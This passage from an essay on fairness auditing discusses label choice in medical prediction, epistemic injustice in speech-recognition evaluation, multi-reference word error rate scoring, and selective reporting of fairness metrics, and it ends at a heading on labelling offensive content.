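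The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' scores on a knee pain questionnaire from the X-rays alone. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that 2,877 people were in the training group and 1,295 were in the group used to check the results. The researchers then compared the pain of Black and other patients whose knees had the same severity, measured first by the radiologists' grades and then by the network's predictions.

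The grades explained 9% of the racial difference in pain (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's predictions explained 43%. If Black patients' pain scores averaged 10 points worse, the difference would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among those with the same predicted pain. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. Networks trained without minority patients did worse than networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

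The network was given only X-rays, so the images must contain information about pain that the grades leave out. The researchers conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee itself. That seems likely, but an X-ray can also show signs of other things related to pain, such as body weight, and a network might learn from those. More than half of the racial difference remained unexplained.

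The radiologist's grade records visible damage to the knee and the patient's pain score records how much it hurts, so both are legitimate labels. A system that reproduced the radiologists' grades perfectly would have no errors for any group in an audit against those grades. But if doctors used its output to judge pain, they would underestimate the pain of Black patients on average. This could affect treatment, since doctors consider severity when deciding who should have a knee replacement.

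### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Two possible labels aren't always both legitimate. The health programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 selected too few Black patients because they used predicted cost as a stand-in for need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these programmes have limited places and are meant to find the patients who would benefit most.

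An audit that used costs as its reference would have missed the bias because, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

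Researchers can check for this fault before they build a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses AEquity, a method that compares how well a model could learn each candidate label for different groups. The test used 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, and three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers conclude that even a sample this small can identify the least biased label.

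Cost would be a good label for an insurer planning next year's budget. As a label for medical need, it gives equally ill people different values when one had better access to a doctor, and no defensible definition of need would do that. Reporting results under both cost and illness, as if they were two professional conventions, would wrongly present cost as a legitimate label for need.

The knee grade can have a similar fault, depending on its use. It is a legitimate record of the damage visible on an X-ray. But when a surgeon uses it to judge how much pain a patient ought to feel, it becomes a proxy, and the knee study suggests that it is a poor one, especially for Black patients.

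## Whether enforcing one reference wrongs the people it penalises

When a health programme uses cost as its label for need, the label clearly harms the patients who lose care as a result. It is less clear who is harmed when an auditor scores a speech recogniser against a clean transcript, which is a legitimate label for some purposes. Choi and colleagues argue that the speakers suffer an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity to know things and tell others about them.

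The term comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguished two forms in a 2007 book. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker less credence than the speaker deserves, as when a police officer doubts a witness because of her accent. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when gaps in a society's shared tools of interpretation put marginalised groups at a disadvantage in understanding their own distinctive and important experiences (summarised in Goetze, 2018, *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*). Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s. Women experienced it but had no common name for it, so they had trouble explaining to others what was wrong.

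### The argument

Choi and colleagues spread their argument over several sections, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Conventions that suit the speech of people with aphasia already exist. Clinicians use verbatim transcripts, and the CHAT format has codes for timed pauses and for words with the wrong sounds in them.
2. Standard evaluations leave these conventions out and score every speaker against clean transcripts.
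3. The cost falls unequally. For one verbatim system, enforcing the clean reference cost speakers with non-fluent aphasia 8.18 percentage points more than it cost the control group.
4. Therefore, these speakers suffer hermeneutical injustice.

The conclusion also needs the premise that an unequal burden of this kind is an injustice. Choi and colleagues call this step the "Fricker bridge" and support it with the work of two other philosophers. Goetze describes hermeneutical ghettoization, in which a group has developed its own concepts for an experience but outsiders lack them, so members understand one another but can't make themselves understood elsewhere. Pohlhaus describes wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which a dominant group refuses to learn concepts that a marginalised group has already worked out. Choi and colleagues think both apply to speech recognition, because clinicians and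 linguists have published suitable conventions and most evaluators don't use them.

The conventions clearly exist, but the claim that evaluations leave them out is too broad. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech. About 59% of the speech recognition papers aimed for intended (clean) transcripts, and most of the others aimed for verbatim ones. Researchers who work with disfluent speech therefore use verbatim references fairly often. General benchmarks rarely do, but LibriSpeech, one of Choi and colleagues' examples, consists of audiobook recordings, which contain few disfluencies to leave out.

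In the aphasia recordings, enforcing one reference does burden some people more than others, though the sample is small. For dialects, Choi and colleagues rely on Heuser and colleagues, who did not compare groups of speakers. The audit of rural and urban students in India is better evidence.

### Who lacks the concepts?

Goetze's case requires a group with its own tools of interpretation. But the verbatim conventions for aphasia came mostly from clinicians and researchers, and when Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia about transcript styles, all six preferred the most heavily cleaned one. Choi and colleagues' phrase "clinical speech communities" puts therapists and patients in one group. If therapists have the tools and benchmark builders don't, the situation looks more like obstruction, another of Goetze's six types, in which some outsiders also have the tools.

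Any evaluator can look up what "verbatim" means, but that only weakly supports the objection that nobody lacks a concept here. *Speak No Evil* explains that the shared resources in Fricker's account are those that just about anyone can use and be understood. A therapist's coding scheme isn't one of them. *Hermeneutical Injustice Distortion and Conceptual Aptness* (Falbo, 2022) also argues that hermeneutical injustice doesn't always involve a missing concept.

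Prejudice is harder to show. *One Too Many Hermeneutical Excess as Hermeneutical Injustice* (2023) defines hermeneutical injustice as occurring when members of marginalised groups can't make their experiences intelligible to others because prejudice about identity has left the shared concepts deficient. The error rates that Choi and colleagues report don't show why benchmark builders chose clean transcripts. The builders may have wanted readable text, copied earlier benchmarks, or tried to save money, since every additional convention means paying transcribers again. Wilful ignorance is harder still to show, because it requires that evaluators knew of the alternatives and refused them. Choi and colleagues infer a refusal because the conventions are available but unused. The conventions would also be unused if most evaluators had never thought about the question.

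They reply, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that when injustice is part of how institutions work, individual open-mindedness can't remove it, just as individual charity can't remove structural poverty. On this view, people may be wronged simply because they had no say in the rules, even if no evaluator today is prejudiced. Fewer than 20% of the papers in the review by Toyin and colleagues reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with speech therapists, and most of that collaboration was on collecting and labelling data. This is some evidence of exclusion, but the figure covers projects with verbatim transcripts as well as those with clean ones.

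### From a score to a harm

An error rate measures how well a recogniser performs. If a system does badly on speakers with aphasia, the auditor concludes that the system is poor, not that the speakers are less believable. Choi and colleagues write that such speakers receive "systematically lower credibility assessments", but a speech audit doesn't assess anyone's credibility. The score can harm a speaker only if it influences something else.

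Enforcing one reference could influence which product people buy. In the benchmark by Toyin and colleagues, a therapist who saw only the clean scores would pass over the model that produces the best verbatim transcripts.

The score could also influence what developers build. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, tested Apple's recogniser on recordings of 91 people who stutter, and counted errors against the words each speaker had meant to say. They then wrote software that deleted "oh", which the recogniser often typed in place of a filler, and any repetition that a language model scored as unlikely. For the 41 speakers in the test group, all with moderate or severe stutters, this reduced the average word error rate from 25.4% to 18.1%. Retuning the recogniser as well brought it down to 9.9%. The intended words are a sensible target for dictation,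 but software built to match them deletes evidence that a therapist needs. The researchers warn that the software might also delete the deliberate repetition in "I am so so happy".

The same study gives a more direct reason for an epistemic complaint. Annotators guessed what the speakers had meant to say, and the speakers never confirmed the guesses. Lea and colleagues acknowledge that asking the speakers would have been better. A speaker seems to have a stronger grievance when a stranger wrongly guesses their intended words and they have no chance to correct the guess than when their recogniser gets a poor score.

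Third, readers may take a high error rate as a sign that a group's speech is defective. Choi and colleagues worry about this, but their experiment measures only the scores, not any effect on purchases, development or attitudes.

A large measured gap can also help the people concerned, because it gives developers more reason to fix the problem. In the tests by Lea and colleagues, the average error rate was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for a moderate one and 49.2% for a severe one. The recogniser also stopped listening too early in 23.8% of the test group's utterances, against a target of 3% for the general population. The researchers responded by making it wait longer. The smallest adjustment reduced early cut-offs to 4.9% and increased the typical delay after a speaker finished from about half a second to 1.7 seconds.

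But when a mismatched reference has enlarged a gap, developers may fix the wrong thing. They can shrink the gap by deleting disfluencies, without recognising any more of the words. The rate of early cut-offs doesn't have this problem, because it is the same under every transcription convention.

### A penalty that depends on the system

Choi and colleagues' results suggest that the clean convention is not in itself biased against people with aphasia, because whether it penalised them depended on the system tested. With clean references, speakers with non-fluent aphasia incurred an extra penalty under Rev AI's verbatim modes but not under its non-verbatim ones. With verbatim references, which are supposed to suit these speakers, the pattern reversed and the penalties were larger (9.12 and 9.76 points, against 8.18 and 4.00).

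A mismatch between system and reference explains this better than a fixed bias in either convention does. An auditor could remove the extra penalty by switching the recogniser to the mode that matches the reference. Still, a mismatch nearly always penalises people with aphasia more than other speakers, which is a good reason to avoid mismatches but not evidence that the people who wrote or chose the clean convention were prejudiced.

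Choi and colleagues say that when system and reference match, the difference in penalties approaches zero "not because injustice disappears" but because the matching convention serves all groups equally well. For them, the injustice lies in the choice of which convention to enforce. But if the injustice can persist when the difference is zero, the difference is a poor measure of it. A recogniser that outputs nothing also has a penalty of zero, since its error rate is 100% under every convention. Choi and colleagues accept this, because they designed the penalty to isolate the effect of the reference. But a speaker whose words the system omits entirely has a far more serious complaint than one whose repetitions count as insertions.

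### What speakers want

The best defence of a single reference is based on the system's purpose. A company that sells dictation software to people who stutter needs to know whether the software types what they meant, and one clean reference lets the company compare its product with others on that measure. This is the prescriptive approach to labelling, and Toyin and colleagues also recommend matching the reference to the use in their benchmark paper.

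The defence is stronger if the speakers themselves want clean text, and many people who stutter do. Toyin and colleagues surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. The people who stutter generally rated intended transcripts as more useful than verbatim ones, while the therapists preferred verbatim. In Lea and colleagues' survey of 61 people who stutter, one respondent complained that when they dictate text messages, "all my disfluencies are written down", so the messages make no sense and have to be typed by hand. Only a few respondents raised this, though, and misheard words were a much more common complaint.

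Researchers can also read too much into such answers. In interviews for *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a system that turns stuttered speech into fluent output, two-thirds of participants said their stuttering made it harder for listeners to understand them. The researchers concluded that people who stutter need automatic "repair". Someone could agree that listeners struggle and still want listeners to be more patient, or software to allow them more time. A third wanted to compare the original with the repaired version. Lea and colleagues expect that some users won't want a system to "fix" their speech, citing earlier work in which people who stutter said they wanted to "stammer openly".

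Choi and colleagues' argument concerns how researchers evaluate systems, and they accept that a product may give its users clean text, so a preference for clean text doesn't refute them. But many of the speakers would choose a clean transcript, which makes it harder to say that clean references exclude their own way of representing their speech.

The defence is weaker for dialects. Deleting a repeated word usually keeps the speaker's message, but standardising dialect grammar can change it, as when "she be working", which means she works regularly, becomes "she is working". An auditor can't assume that dialect speakers want their grammar standardised just because some people want their repetitions removed.

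### Changing one's speech for a machine

Evidence about what dialect speakers want is scarce. In the closest study, *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022), 30 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit kept diaries of health questions and later put questions to a Google Home smart speaker.

Many participants said they had to change their words, pronunciation or tone for the device to understand them. One compared this to code-switching, in which many Black Americans change how they speak at work and in other settings where they expect people to judge them. Another summed up the rule as "No ebonic". Participants mentioned avoiding "gonna" and "fixin". Some found the effort so tiring that it defeated the purpose of a device they could simply talk to. When the device failed to understand, participants often dropped the question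 and asked something else.

Choi and colleagues interpret this as testimonial smothering, the philosopher Dotson's term for people censoring themselves because they expect an audience not to give their words proper credit. The term fits fairly well. A person who gives up on a question about diabetes has lost a chance to learn something, unlike someone whose recording counts towards an error rate, who may never hear about it.

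The study can't show how much of the trouble came from dialect. More than half the participants had never used a smart speaker, and all but two had difficulty with the phrase that wakes it up. The device also interrupted people mid-question, as voice assistants do to people who stutter. Harrington and colleagues think cultural background explains many of the failures better than age does, but they had no comparison group and did not measure recognition errors.

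They did not examine reference transcripts either. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the services they tested failed because developers had trained them on too little Black speech. If the same is true of voice assistants, using a different reference in an audit won't make them recognise anyone's speech better, though it could show which systems rewrite dialect grammar. The study also doesn't establish how its participants would want their words written. A person who resents having to avoid "fixin" when speaking might want it kept in a text to a friend but changed in a letter to a doctor.

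### Using a convention without calling it the truth

Choi and colleagues don't insist that every evaluator pay for several sets of transcripts, but they do distinguish between two ways of using one. An evaluator who acknowledges that other conventions are legitimate would report "WER = 15% (non-verbatim)", while one who treats the chosen transcript as the true one would report "WER = 15%". Adding the label, they write, "costs nothing and changes everything". Toyin and colleagues make a similar point about stuttering: an evaluator who doesn't disclose the choice has still decided how a person's speech ought to look, but has made the decision hard to see. In about 7% of the papers they reviewed on recognising stuttered speech, they couldn't tell which kind of transcript the researchers were aiming for.

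A label disclosing the convention is worth adding, but it creates a problem for the larger argument. It doesn't change any error rate, so the extra penalty would still be 8.18 points. If the injustice is the unequal penalty, an evaluator who discloses the convention still commits it. If the injustice is presenting a choice as a fact, the penalty doesn't measure it, and an evaluator could commit it even when every group has the same error rate.

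The complaint about presentation is easier to defend. An evaluator who names the convention and can justify it by a purpose the speakers share doesn't obviously wrong them, even if another convention would give a smaller gap. When evaluators hide the convention, a clinic can't tell whether the score measures what it needs to know, and the speakers can't object to a rule they don't know about.

This complaint is most serious when people rely on the transcript instead of hearing the speaker. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal that included the sentence "he finna shoot me". If a court reporter had added "was" to that sentence and certified the transcript as verbatim, the judges would have weighed testimony the witness never gave. That would wrong the witness as a source of knowledge, regardless of the error rate the reporter or a machine had achieved.

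## Scoring transcripts against several references

An auditor who has both a verbatim and a clean transcript of every recording can accept whichever wording is closer to the system's output, count errors only in the words that both transcripts share, or publish a separate score for each convention. On one collection of podcasts, the same OpenAI system's error rate ranged from 4.43% to 11.21% depending on the scoring choice.

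### Accepting the closest wording

McNamara and colleagues tried best-match scoring on Rev16 (their 16 hours of podcasts) and on ten hours of Earnings-22, a collection of English-language earnings calls by companies from many countries. Both collections already had verbatim transcripts, and the researchers ordered a clean set from Rev.

Their software aligns the two transcripts word by word and joins them into a graph. The graph has a single path where the transcribers wrote the same words. Where they differ, it forks into one branch for each version, and the branches meet again at the next shared word. The software then finds the route closest to the system's output and computes the word error rate against that route.

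The error rate depends on how large the forks are. Suppose the verbatim transcript has "they was fixing to leave" and the clean one has "they were about to leave". A word-level graph forks separately at each pair of differing words, so it contains four sentences, including "they were fixing to leave". A span-level graph treats neighbouring differences as one fork and contains only the two sentences that the transcribers wrote. A system that outputs "they were fixing to leave" has an error rate of 0% on the word-level graph and 20% on the span-level one.

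Some of the extra sentences that these graphs add are nonsense. One of McNamara and colleagues' word-level graphs contained "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". They therefore chose span-level graphs, although word-level graphs gave lower error rates. Span-level graphs still contain sentences that nobody wrote, because a route can follow the verbatim transcript at one fork and the clean one at the next. Ten separate two-way forks give 1,024 routes. McNamara and colleagues left it to future work to have people check whether the sentences in their graphs are plausible. In a similar scheme for Japanese spelling, human raters found 95.4% of the accepted variants plausible.

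Let R be the set of original transcripts, S the set of routes through the span-level graph and W the set of routes through the word-level graph. S contains everything in R, and W contains everything in S. Since adding members to a set can't raise its minimum, for any output h

$$\min_{r \in W}\text{WER}(h,r) \;\leq\; \min_{r \in S}\text{WER}(h,r) \;\leq\; \min_{r \in R}\text{WER}(h,r)$$

The table shows results from 2024 with span-level graphs. Its last column counts errors only in the words that both transcripts share.

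| Collection and system | Verbatim | Non-verbatim | Best match | Agreed words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev16, OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |
| Rev16, Rev AI verbatim mode | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Rev16, Rev AI non-verbatim mode | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |
| Earnings-22, OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Earnings-22, Rev AI verbatim mode | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
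| Earnings-22, Rev AI non-verbatim mode | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |

Deletions and insertions explain why OpenAI's error rate fell so far on Rev16. Against the verbatim transcripts, deletions were 6.9% of words and insertions were 1.4%. Against the clean ones, deletions fell to 2.7% but insertions rose to 4.6%. The system seems to have kept some disfluencies and dropped others, so its output differed in part from both transcripts. Best-match scoring kept both rates low, with deletions at 2.5% and insertions at 1.4%.

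On Earnings-22, OpenAI's system scored worse than the matching Rev AI mode under each single reference but had the lowest best-match score. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev AI reproduces the style of the transcripts better and OpenAI captures their content better. That's plausible, but best-match scoring also doesn't penalize inconsistent style. OpenAI's score improved by 1.91 percentage points over its better single reference, compared with only 0.08 for Rev AI's non-verbatim mode. A company that wanted consistently clean transcripts of its calls would have done better with Rev AI.

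A best-match score can be higher than a single-reference score if the software doesn't find the best route. McNamara and colleagues' software takes shortcuts to save time, and it gave NVIDIA's Canary-1B a best-match score of 15.69% on Earnings-22, although the model scored 8.26% against the clean transcripts alone. The researchers traced this to one file in which the model had hallucinated a large amount of text. An auditor can easily catch such failures by comparing the two scores.

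Best-match scoring also gives a recogniser credit for making the same mistake as a transcriber. If one transcriber mishears "meant" as "mint" and the recogniser does the same, the closest match contains "mint" and the error isn't counted. McNamara and colleagues suggest that with three or more transcripts, a vote could correct such mistakes. But if two of the three were clean transcripts, the vote would also delete every repeated word in the verbatim one. To avoid this, the auditor would have to hold the vote among transcripts that follow the same convention, which means paying for several transcripts in each convention.

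### Groups with different numbers of references

Adding a reference can lower the ideal best-match score but never raise it, so two groups' scores are hard to compare when one group has more references.

Suppose a recogniser mishears 5% of words for both groups. Another 10% of words have two acceptable forms, and the recogniser's choice matches the transcriber's half the time. With one transcript per recording, both groups have an error rate of 10%. If the auditor then buys a second transcript for group A that uses the other form of each of those words, and counts either form as correct, A's rate falls to 5% while B's stays at 10%. The gap of 5 percentage points comes entirely from paying for more transcripts for group A.

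In real benchmarks, the number of references can differ by language. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100 hours of speech in 22 Indian languages, many of which have flexible spelling. They ran several speech recognisers on each recording and merged the outputs into a list of candidate spellings for each position in the sentence. Then 133 annotators removed wrong candidates and added missing ones. The average number of acceptable variants per word ranges from 1.3 for Bodo and Nepali to 1.9 for Kannada, Kashmiri and Maithili.

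Some of that difference is probably legitimate, since one language may have more accepted spellings than another, but some could come from stricter or less thorough annotators. The number of variants alone doesn't explain the error rates. Kannada was among the languages with the most variants, yet Kannada-speaking districts in northern Karnataka had some of the highest error rates in the study, at 48% to 55%. The scoring may also favour the recognisers that supplied the candidates, because annotators were shown those systems' spellings but had to think of other systems' spellings themselves.

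Buying the same number of transcripts for each group only partly solves the problem, because two transcripts may cover nearly every acceptable wording of standard English but only a few spellings of an Egyptian Arabic word that has more than 20. An auditor could keep adding references for each group until that group's error rate stops falling, and report how many references each group needed.

Speech that transcribers can't make out needs separate treatment. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) lets annotators write several acceptable options inside one transcript and mark unclear speech with a wildcard, which matches any words or none. Annotators then don't have to guess, but Sedukhin and Kostin warn that heavy use of wildcards lowers error rates considerably. In the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used, transcribers had marked unintelligible speech in more of the Black speakers'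 snippets than the white speakers'. Replacing those marks with wildcards would excuse more errors for the Black speakers and could narrow the gap in error rates even if recognition didn't improve. An auditor who uses wildcards should therefore report how often they occur in each group.

### Counting only the agreed words

Agreement-only scoring leaves out every word on which the references differ. McNamara and colleagues call the shared words "gold" and calculate

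$$\text{agreement-only WER} = \frac{\text{errors in the agreed words}}{\text{number of agreed words}}$$

This helps when comparing systems that write in different styles, because the denominators differ less than with best-match scoring. On Rev16, the route for NVIDIA's Parakeet-CTC had 1.2% more words than the one for OpenAI's system, but the difference was only 0.3% among agreed words.

Systems have higher error rates on the contested words than on the agreed ones. On Rev16, OpenAI's best-match score covers 182,711 reference words, of which 169,979 are agreed. Multiplying these counts by their error rates gives about 9,960 errors in total and 7,530 in the agreed words. The other 2,430 errors fall in the 12,732 contested words, an error rate of about 19%, even though the system could match either transcript. The same calculation for both collections and for Parakeet-CTC gives rates of 17%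 to 23%. The transcripts may differ in these passages partly because the speech was hard to hear.

Scoring only the words that transcribers agree on can miss the errors a fairness audit may be looking for. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal involving the sentence "he finna shoot me". If one transcriber writes it as spoken and another writes "he is about to shoot me", they agree only on "he", "shoot" and "me". A recogniser that outputs "he didn't shoot me" gets all three words right, so its agreement-only error rate is 0% even though it has reversed the testimony. Best-match scoring would at least count one error in four words.

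Scoring only the words on which the references agree can hide an entire gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a system gets 5% of agreed words and 25% of contested words wrong for both groups, and that 20% of the words are contested for group A but only 5% for group B. The overall error rates are 9% and 6%, but agreement-only scoring gives 5% for both. An auditor who uses it should also report, for each group, what share of the words it leaves out and how many errors they contain.

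Wagner and colleagues avoid some of this loss with the content loss rate, the share of words in the clean transcript that are missing from the output. It ignores disfluencies, but it also ignores words that the system invented, so an auditor would need another measure for those. It would also ignore "finna" if the clean transcript had replaced it.

### A separate score for each convention

Choi and colleagues would keep the references apart. If E(p) is a system's error rate under convention p, and P is the set of legitimate conventions, they propose reporting either the lowest and highest rates or the complete list:

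$$\text{WER-Range} = \left[\min_{p \in P} E(p),\; \max_{p \in P} E(p)\right] \qquad \text{WER-Set} = \{(p, E(p)) : p \in P\}$$

The WER-Range for Rev AI v2's verbatim mode on the aphasia recordings is 9.81% to 17.38%. The WER-Set lists the score under each of the three conventions. This is more useful because a clinic that needs verbatim transcripts can find the score that applies to it. With only three conventions, the set takes barely more space than the range.

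A system can have a narrow range and still have a high error rate. CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range of the seven configurations, at 4.45 points, but its error rate ranged from 26.20% to 30.65%.

A WER-Range shows how the result for the same recordings changes with the scoring rule. A confidence interval looks similar, but it reflects how much the result might change with a different sample of recordings, and it generally shrinks as the auditor adds recordings. More recordings won't reliably narrow a WER-Range, and adding a convention can only widen it or leave it unchanged. Both ends of the range are estimates, so each needs its own confidence interval, especially for a group of 12 speakers.

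Choi and colleagues reject averaging the scores from different transcription conventions into one. An average gives verbatim and clean transcripts equal weight, although a therapist and a caption writer would weight them differently. It also hides the gap between the two scores, since a system that scores 10% and 14% has the same average as one that scores 5% and 19%. These are good objections to an unexplained average, but a hospital that needs clean text for 80% of its recordings and verbatim text for the rest could reasonably use those shares as weights, provided it also published the separate scores.

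Each group needs its own scores because the overall range can hide how much more one group's scores depend on the transcription convention. The range was 7.57 points wide for all speakers, 4.73 for speakers without aphasia and 12.91 for those with non-fluent aphasia. The two group widths equal the reference penalties because the enforced clean transcript was also the least favourable one.

To find how the gap between groups varies, an auditor should calculate it separately under each convention. Subtracting the ends of the groups' score ranges may mix scores from different conventions. Between fluent aphasia and the control group, the gap was 8.21 points under the legal convention, 10.92 under verbatim and 17.30 under non-verbatim, but subtracting the two groups' lowest scores gives 9.89.

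### What a speaker meant and what a speaker said

Separate scores can also show why a system did badly. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a study of dictation software, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) recorded a team member reading 106 English messages aloud and streamed the recordings to 11 speech recognisers. They scored the results against two references. The script reference is the text the reader was given, and the spoken reference is a record of what the reader said. The two differ in 85 of the messages, mostly because the reader repeated or corrected words.

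The script gives the intended message, so nobody had to guess what the speaker meant, whereas the annotators in Lea and colleagues' study of stuttering had to. The spoken reference leaves out fillers such as "um", so it is not fully verbatim.

Gemini and ElevenLabs each have a setting that removes disfluencies. The table shows their error rates on the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room, with 95% confidence intervals.

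| System and setting | Script reference | Spoken reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% (5.8 to 8.0) | 3.7% (3.0 to 4.4) |
| Gemini, Smart mode | 3.9% (3.2 to 4.7) | 4.6% (3.8 to 5.5) |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% (10.9 to 14.9) | 8.8% (7.1 to 10.8) |
| ElevenLabs, disfluencies removed | 5.1% (4.3 to 5.9) | 4.5% (3.8 to 5.4) |

Gemini's Smart mode had the lowest error against the script, with a statistically clear lead over the next-best setting. Gemini's default setting had the lowest error against the spoken reference, but it led Smart mode by only 0.9 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.8. The study therefore establishes that Smart mode best produces the intended message, but leaves uncertain which setting best records the speech.

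The ranking under the spoken reference also depended on how the researchers built that reference. A program proposed a change to the script wherever several recognisers departed from it in the same way, and one listener accepted or rejected each proposal. When the researchers rebuilt the reference with stricter rules for proposals, Gemini's default setting fell 0.8 points behind Smart mode, although that difference was not clear either.

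Comparing the two scores separates words the reader added from words the system invented. Gemini's default output had extra words amounting to 3.7% of the script, but only 1.6% when scored against the spoken reference, so the reader had said most of them. For ElevenLabs, the figure only fell from 8.1% to 5.7%, so most of its extra words were never spoken. A single best-match score would not show this difference.

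Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a company that makes dictation software, recommend stating which reference an evaluation uses, and using both references to compare clean-up settings. Their data come from one speaker reading prepared text, so their intervals describe variation between messages, not between people, and their comparison of references provides no evidence about group gaps.

### Paying for more transcripts

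Using several references mainly adds human labour. Running a recogniser takes the same time however many references the auditor has, and scoring its output again takes almost no work. But each convention needs its own pass through the audio, so making three sets of transcripts for the nine hours of aphasia interviews meant transcribing about 27 hours of audio. McNamara and colleagues expect a second reference to double the cost of transcription, and think this will discourage people from adopting their method. Choi and colleagues reply that a benchmark's builders pay only once, and that companies advertising their products as accessible to everyone ought to pay for such tests.

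They also suggest a pilot in which the auditor obtains several transcripts for 10% to 20% of the recordings and continues with one convention if the range is narrow. For the aphasia interviews, that would be about 54 to 108 minutes of audio. The auditor should sample enough people from every group and calculate a range for each group, because a simple random sample would include only one or two of the 12 non-fluent speakers, whose scores depend most on the convention.

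Choi and colleagues don't define "narrow". One sensible test is whether the range is small compared with the gap the auditor wants to measure. A 3-point shift from changing the convention matters much more for a gap of 2 points than for one of 14.

Software can reduce the labour. Choi and colleagues propose using simple rules to produce the clean transcript from the verbatim one, but the rules McNamara and colleagues tested missed longer repetitions. Rules that remove "like" as a filler can also remove the verb from "I like tea".

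Wagner and colleagues trained a version of Whisper to add missing disfluencies to a clean transcript, using the recording as a guide. On 1,342 excerpts from meetings, its error against verbatim transcripts was 4.4%, compared with 12.8% for a version that used the audio alone. This could make verbatim references much cheaper to produce, but someone would need to check the results on aphasic or stuttered speech first. References written by a version of Whisper might also favour Whisper in an audit, as the machine-drawn outlines of neck scans favoured a similar model.

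### Choosing a reference after seeing the scores

An auditor with several references can choose to publish only the most flattering score. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) show how much freedom an evaluator can have. They trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether people in the United States have public health insurance, and evaluated each version in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in how they grouped racial categories, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they covered.

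Simson and colleagues measured the gaps between racial groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and used the larger gap as the score. The score runs from 0 (equal rates) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores across the 28 evaluations differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation but 0 under another. They call choosing an evaluation because it gives a better score "fairness hacking".

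Very small groups probably explain part of the extreme spread. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the training data, so some error rates may depend on a handful of people. None of the 28 evaluations changed the labels, so the study doesn't measure the effect of choosing a different reference.

Speech audits offer similar freedom, though. Three transcription conventions, the five levels of cleaning that Mei and colleagues tested, two ways of averaging and the choice between a difference and a ratio give 60 ways to report one group gap. Forbidding conventions designed to suit a particular system doesn't remove this freedom, because every convention could be legitimate and published years earlier. The vendor of a verbatim recogniser could report its gap for non-fluent aphasia as 13.50 points and omit the figure of 21.68.

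An auditor can guard against this by publishing which reference they chose, and why, before running any system. Simson and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. In a speech audit, this would show whether a gap persists in all 60 versions or appears in only a few. Readers would still need to know which versions suit the system's purpose, because a clinic doesn't benefit from a small gap under a convention it will never use.

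### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Choi and colleagues want the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, to name the transcription convention beside each score. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists which of the leaderboard's 12 datasets have transcripts with disfluencies. But the leaderboard removes fillers from both the reference transcript and the system's output before scoring, and it ranks systems by one average error rate without naming a convention.

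Naming a single convention for that average would be difficult because its datasets follow different ones. AMI's meeting transcripts include disfluencies, while those of SPGISpeech, a collection of financial meetings, don't. A recogniser can therefore lose points for writing down repeated words on SPGISpeech and for deleting them on AMI. In March 2026, the top two systems for short English recordings were 0.05 percentage points apart, at 5.42% and 5.47%. In Wagner and colleagues' test, changing the reference for TED-LIUM moved Whisper's score by 1.6 points. A shift of that size on one of the eight datasets would change the average by 0.2 points, though removing fillers would make the shift smaller.

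The leaderboard has since added private recordings to discourage developers from tuning their systems to the public ones. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes separate averages for scripted and conversational speech. All the private conversational datasets have transcripts with disfluencies, so the conversational average mixes conventions less than the main one does. It is still labelled by kind of speech, not by transcription convention. Srivastav and colleagues say only that separating tasks that require verbatim transcripts may be valuable in future.

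*Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026), which shares two contributors with the leaderboard, tests whether a recogniser can follow instructions in ordinary language about how to write numbers, names, disfluencies and capital letters. A fairness auditor could use the same design to request both a verbatim and a clean transcript of every recording and score each against the matching reference.

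## Keeping several judgements when people label content

Transcribers can follow different style guides, but people who disagree about whether a post is offensive often have no written guide. An auditor who wants several reference labels for such a post therefore has to collect them from the raters.

Suppose 20 people rate a post in which a member of a minority group uses a slur that the group has reclaimed. Sixteen raters are outsiders and four belong to the group. Twelve outsiders choose "offensive", while the other four outsiders and all four group members choose "not offensive". The majority label is "offensive", by 12 votes to 8, and it does not show who disagreed.

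### Letting raters mark every reasonable answer

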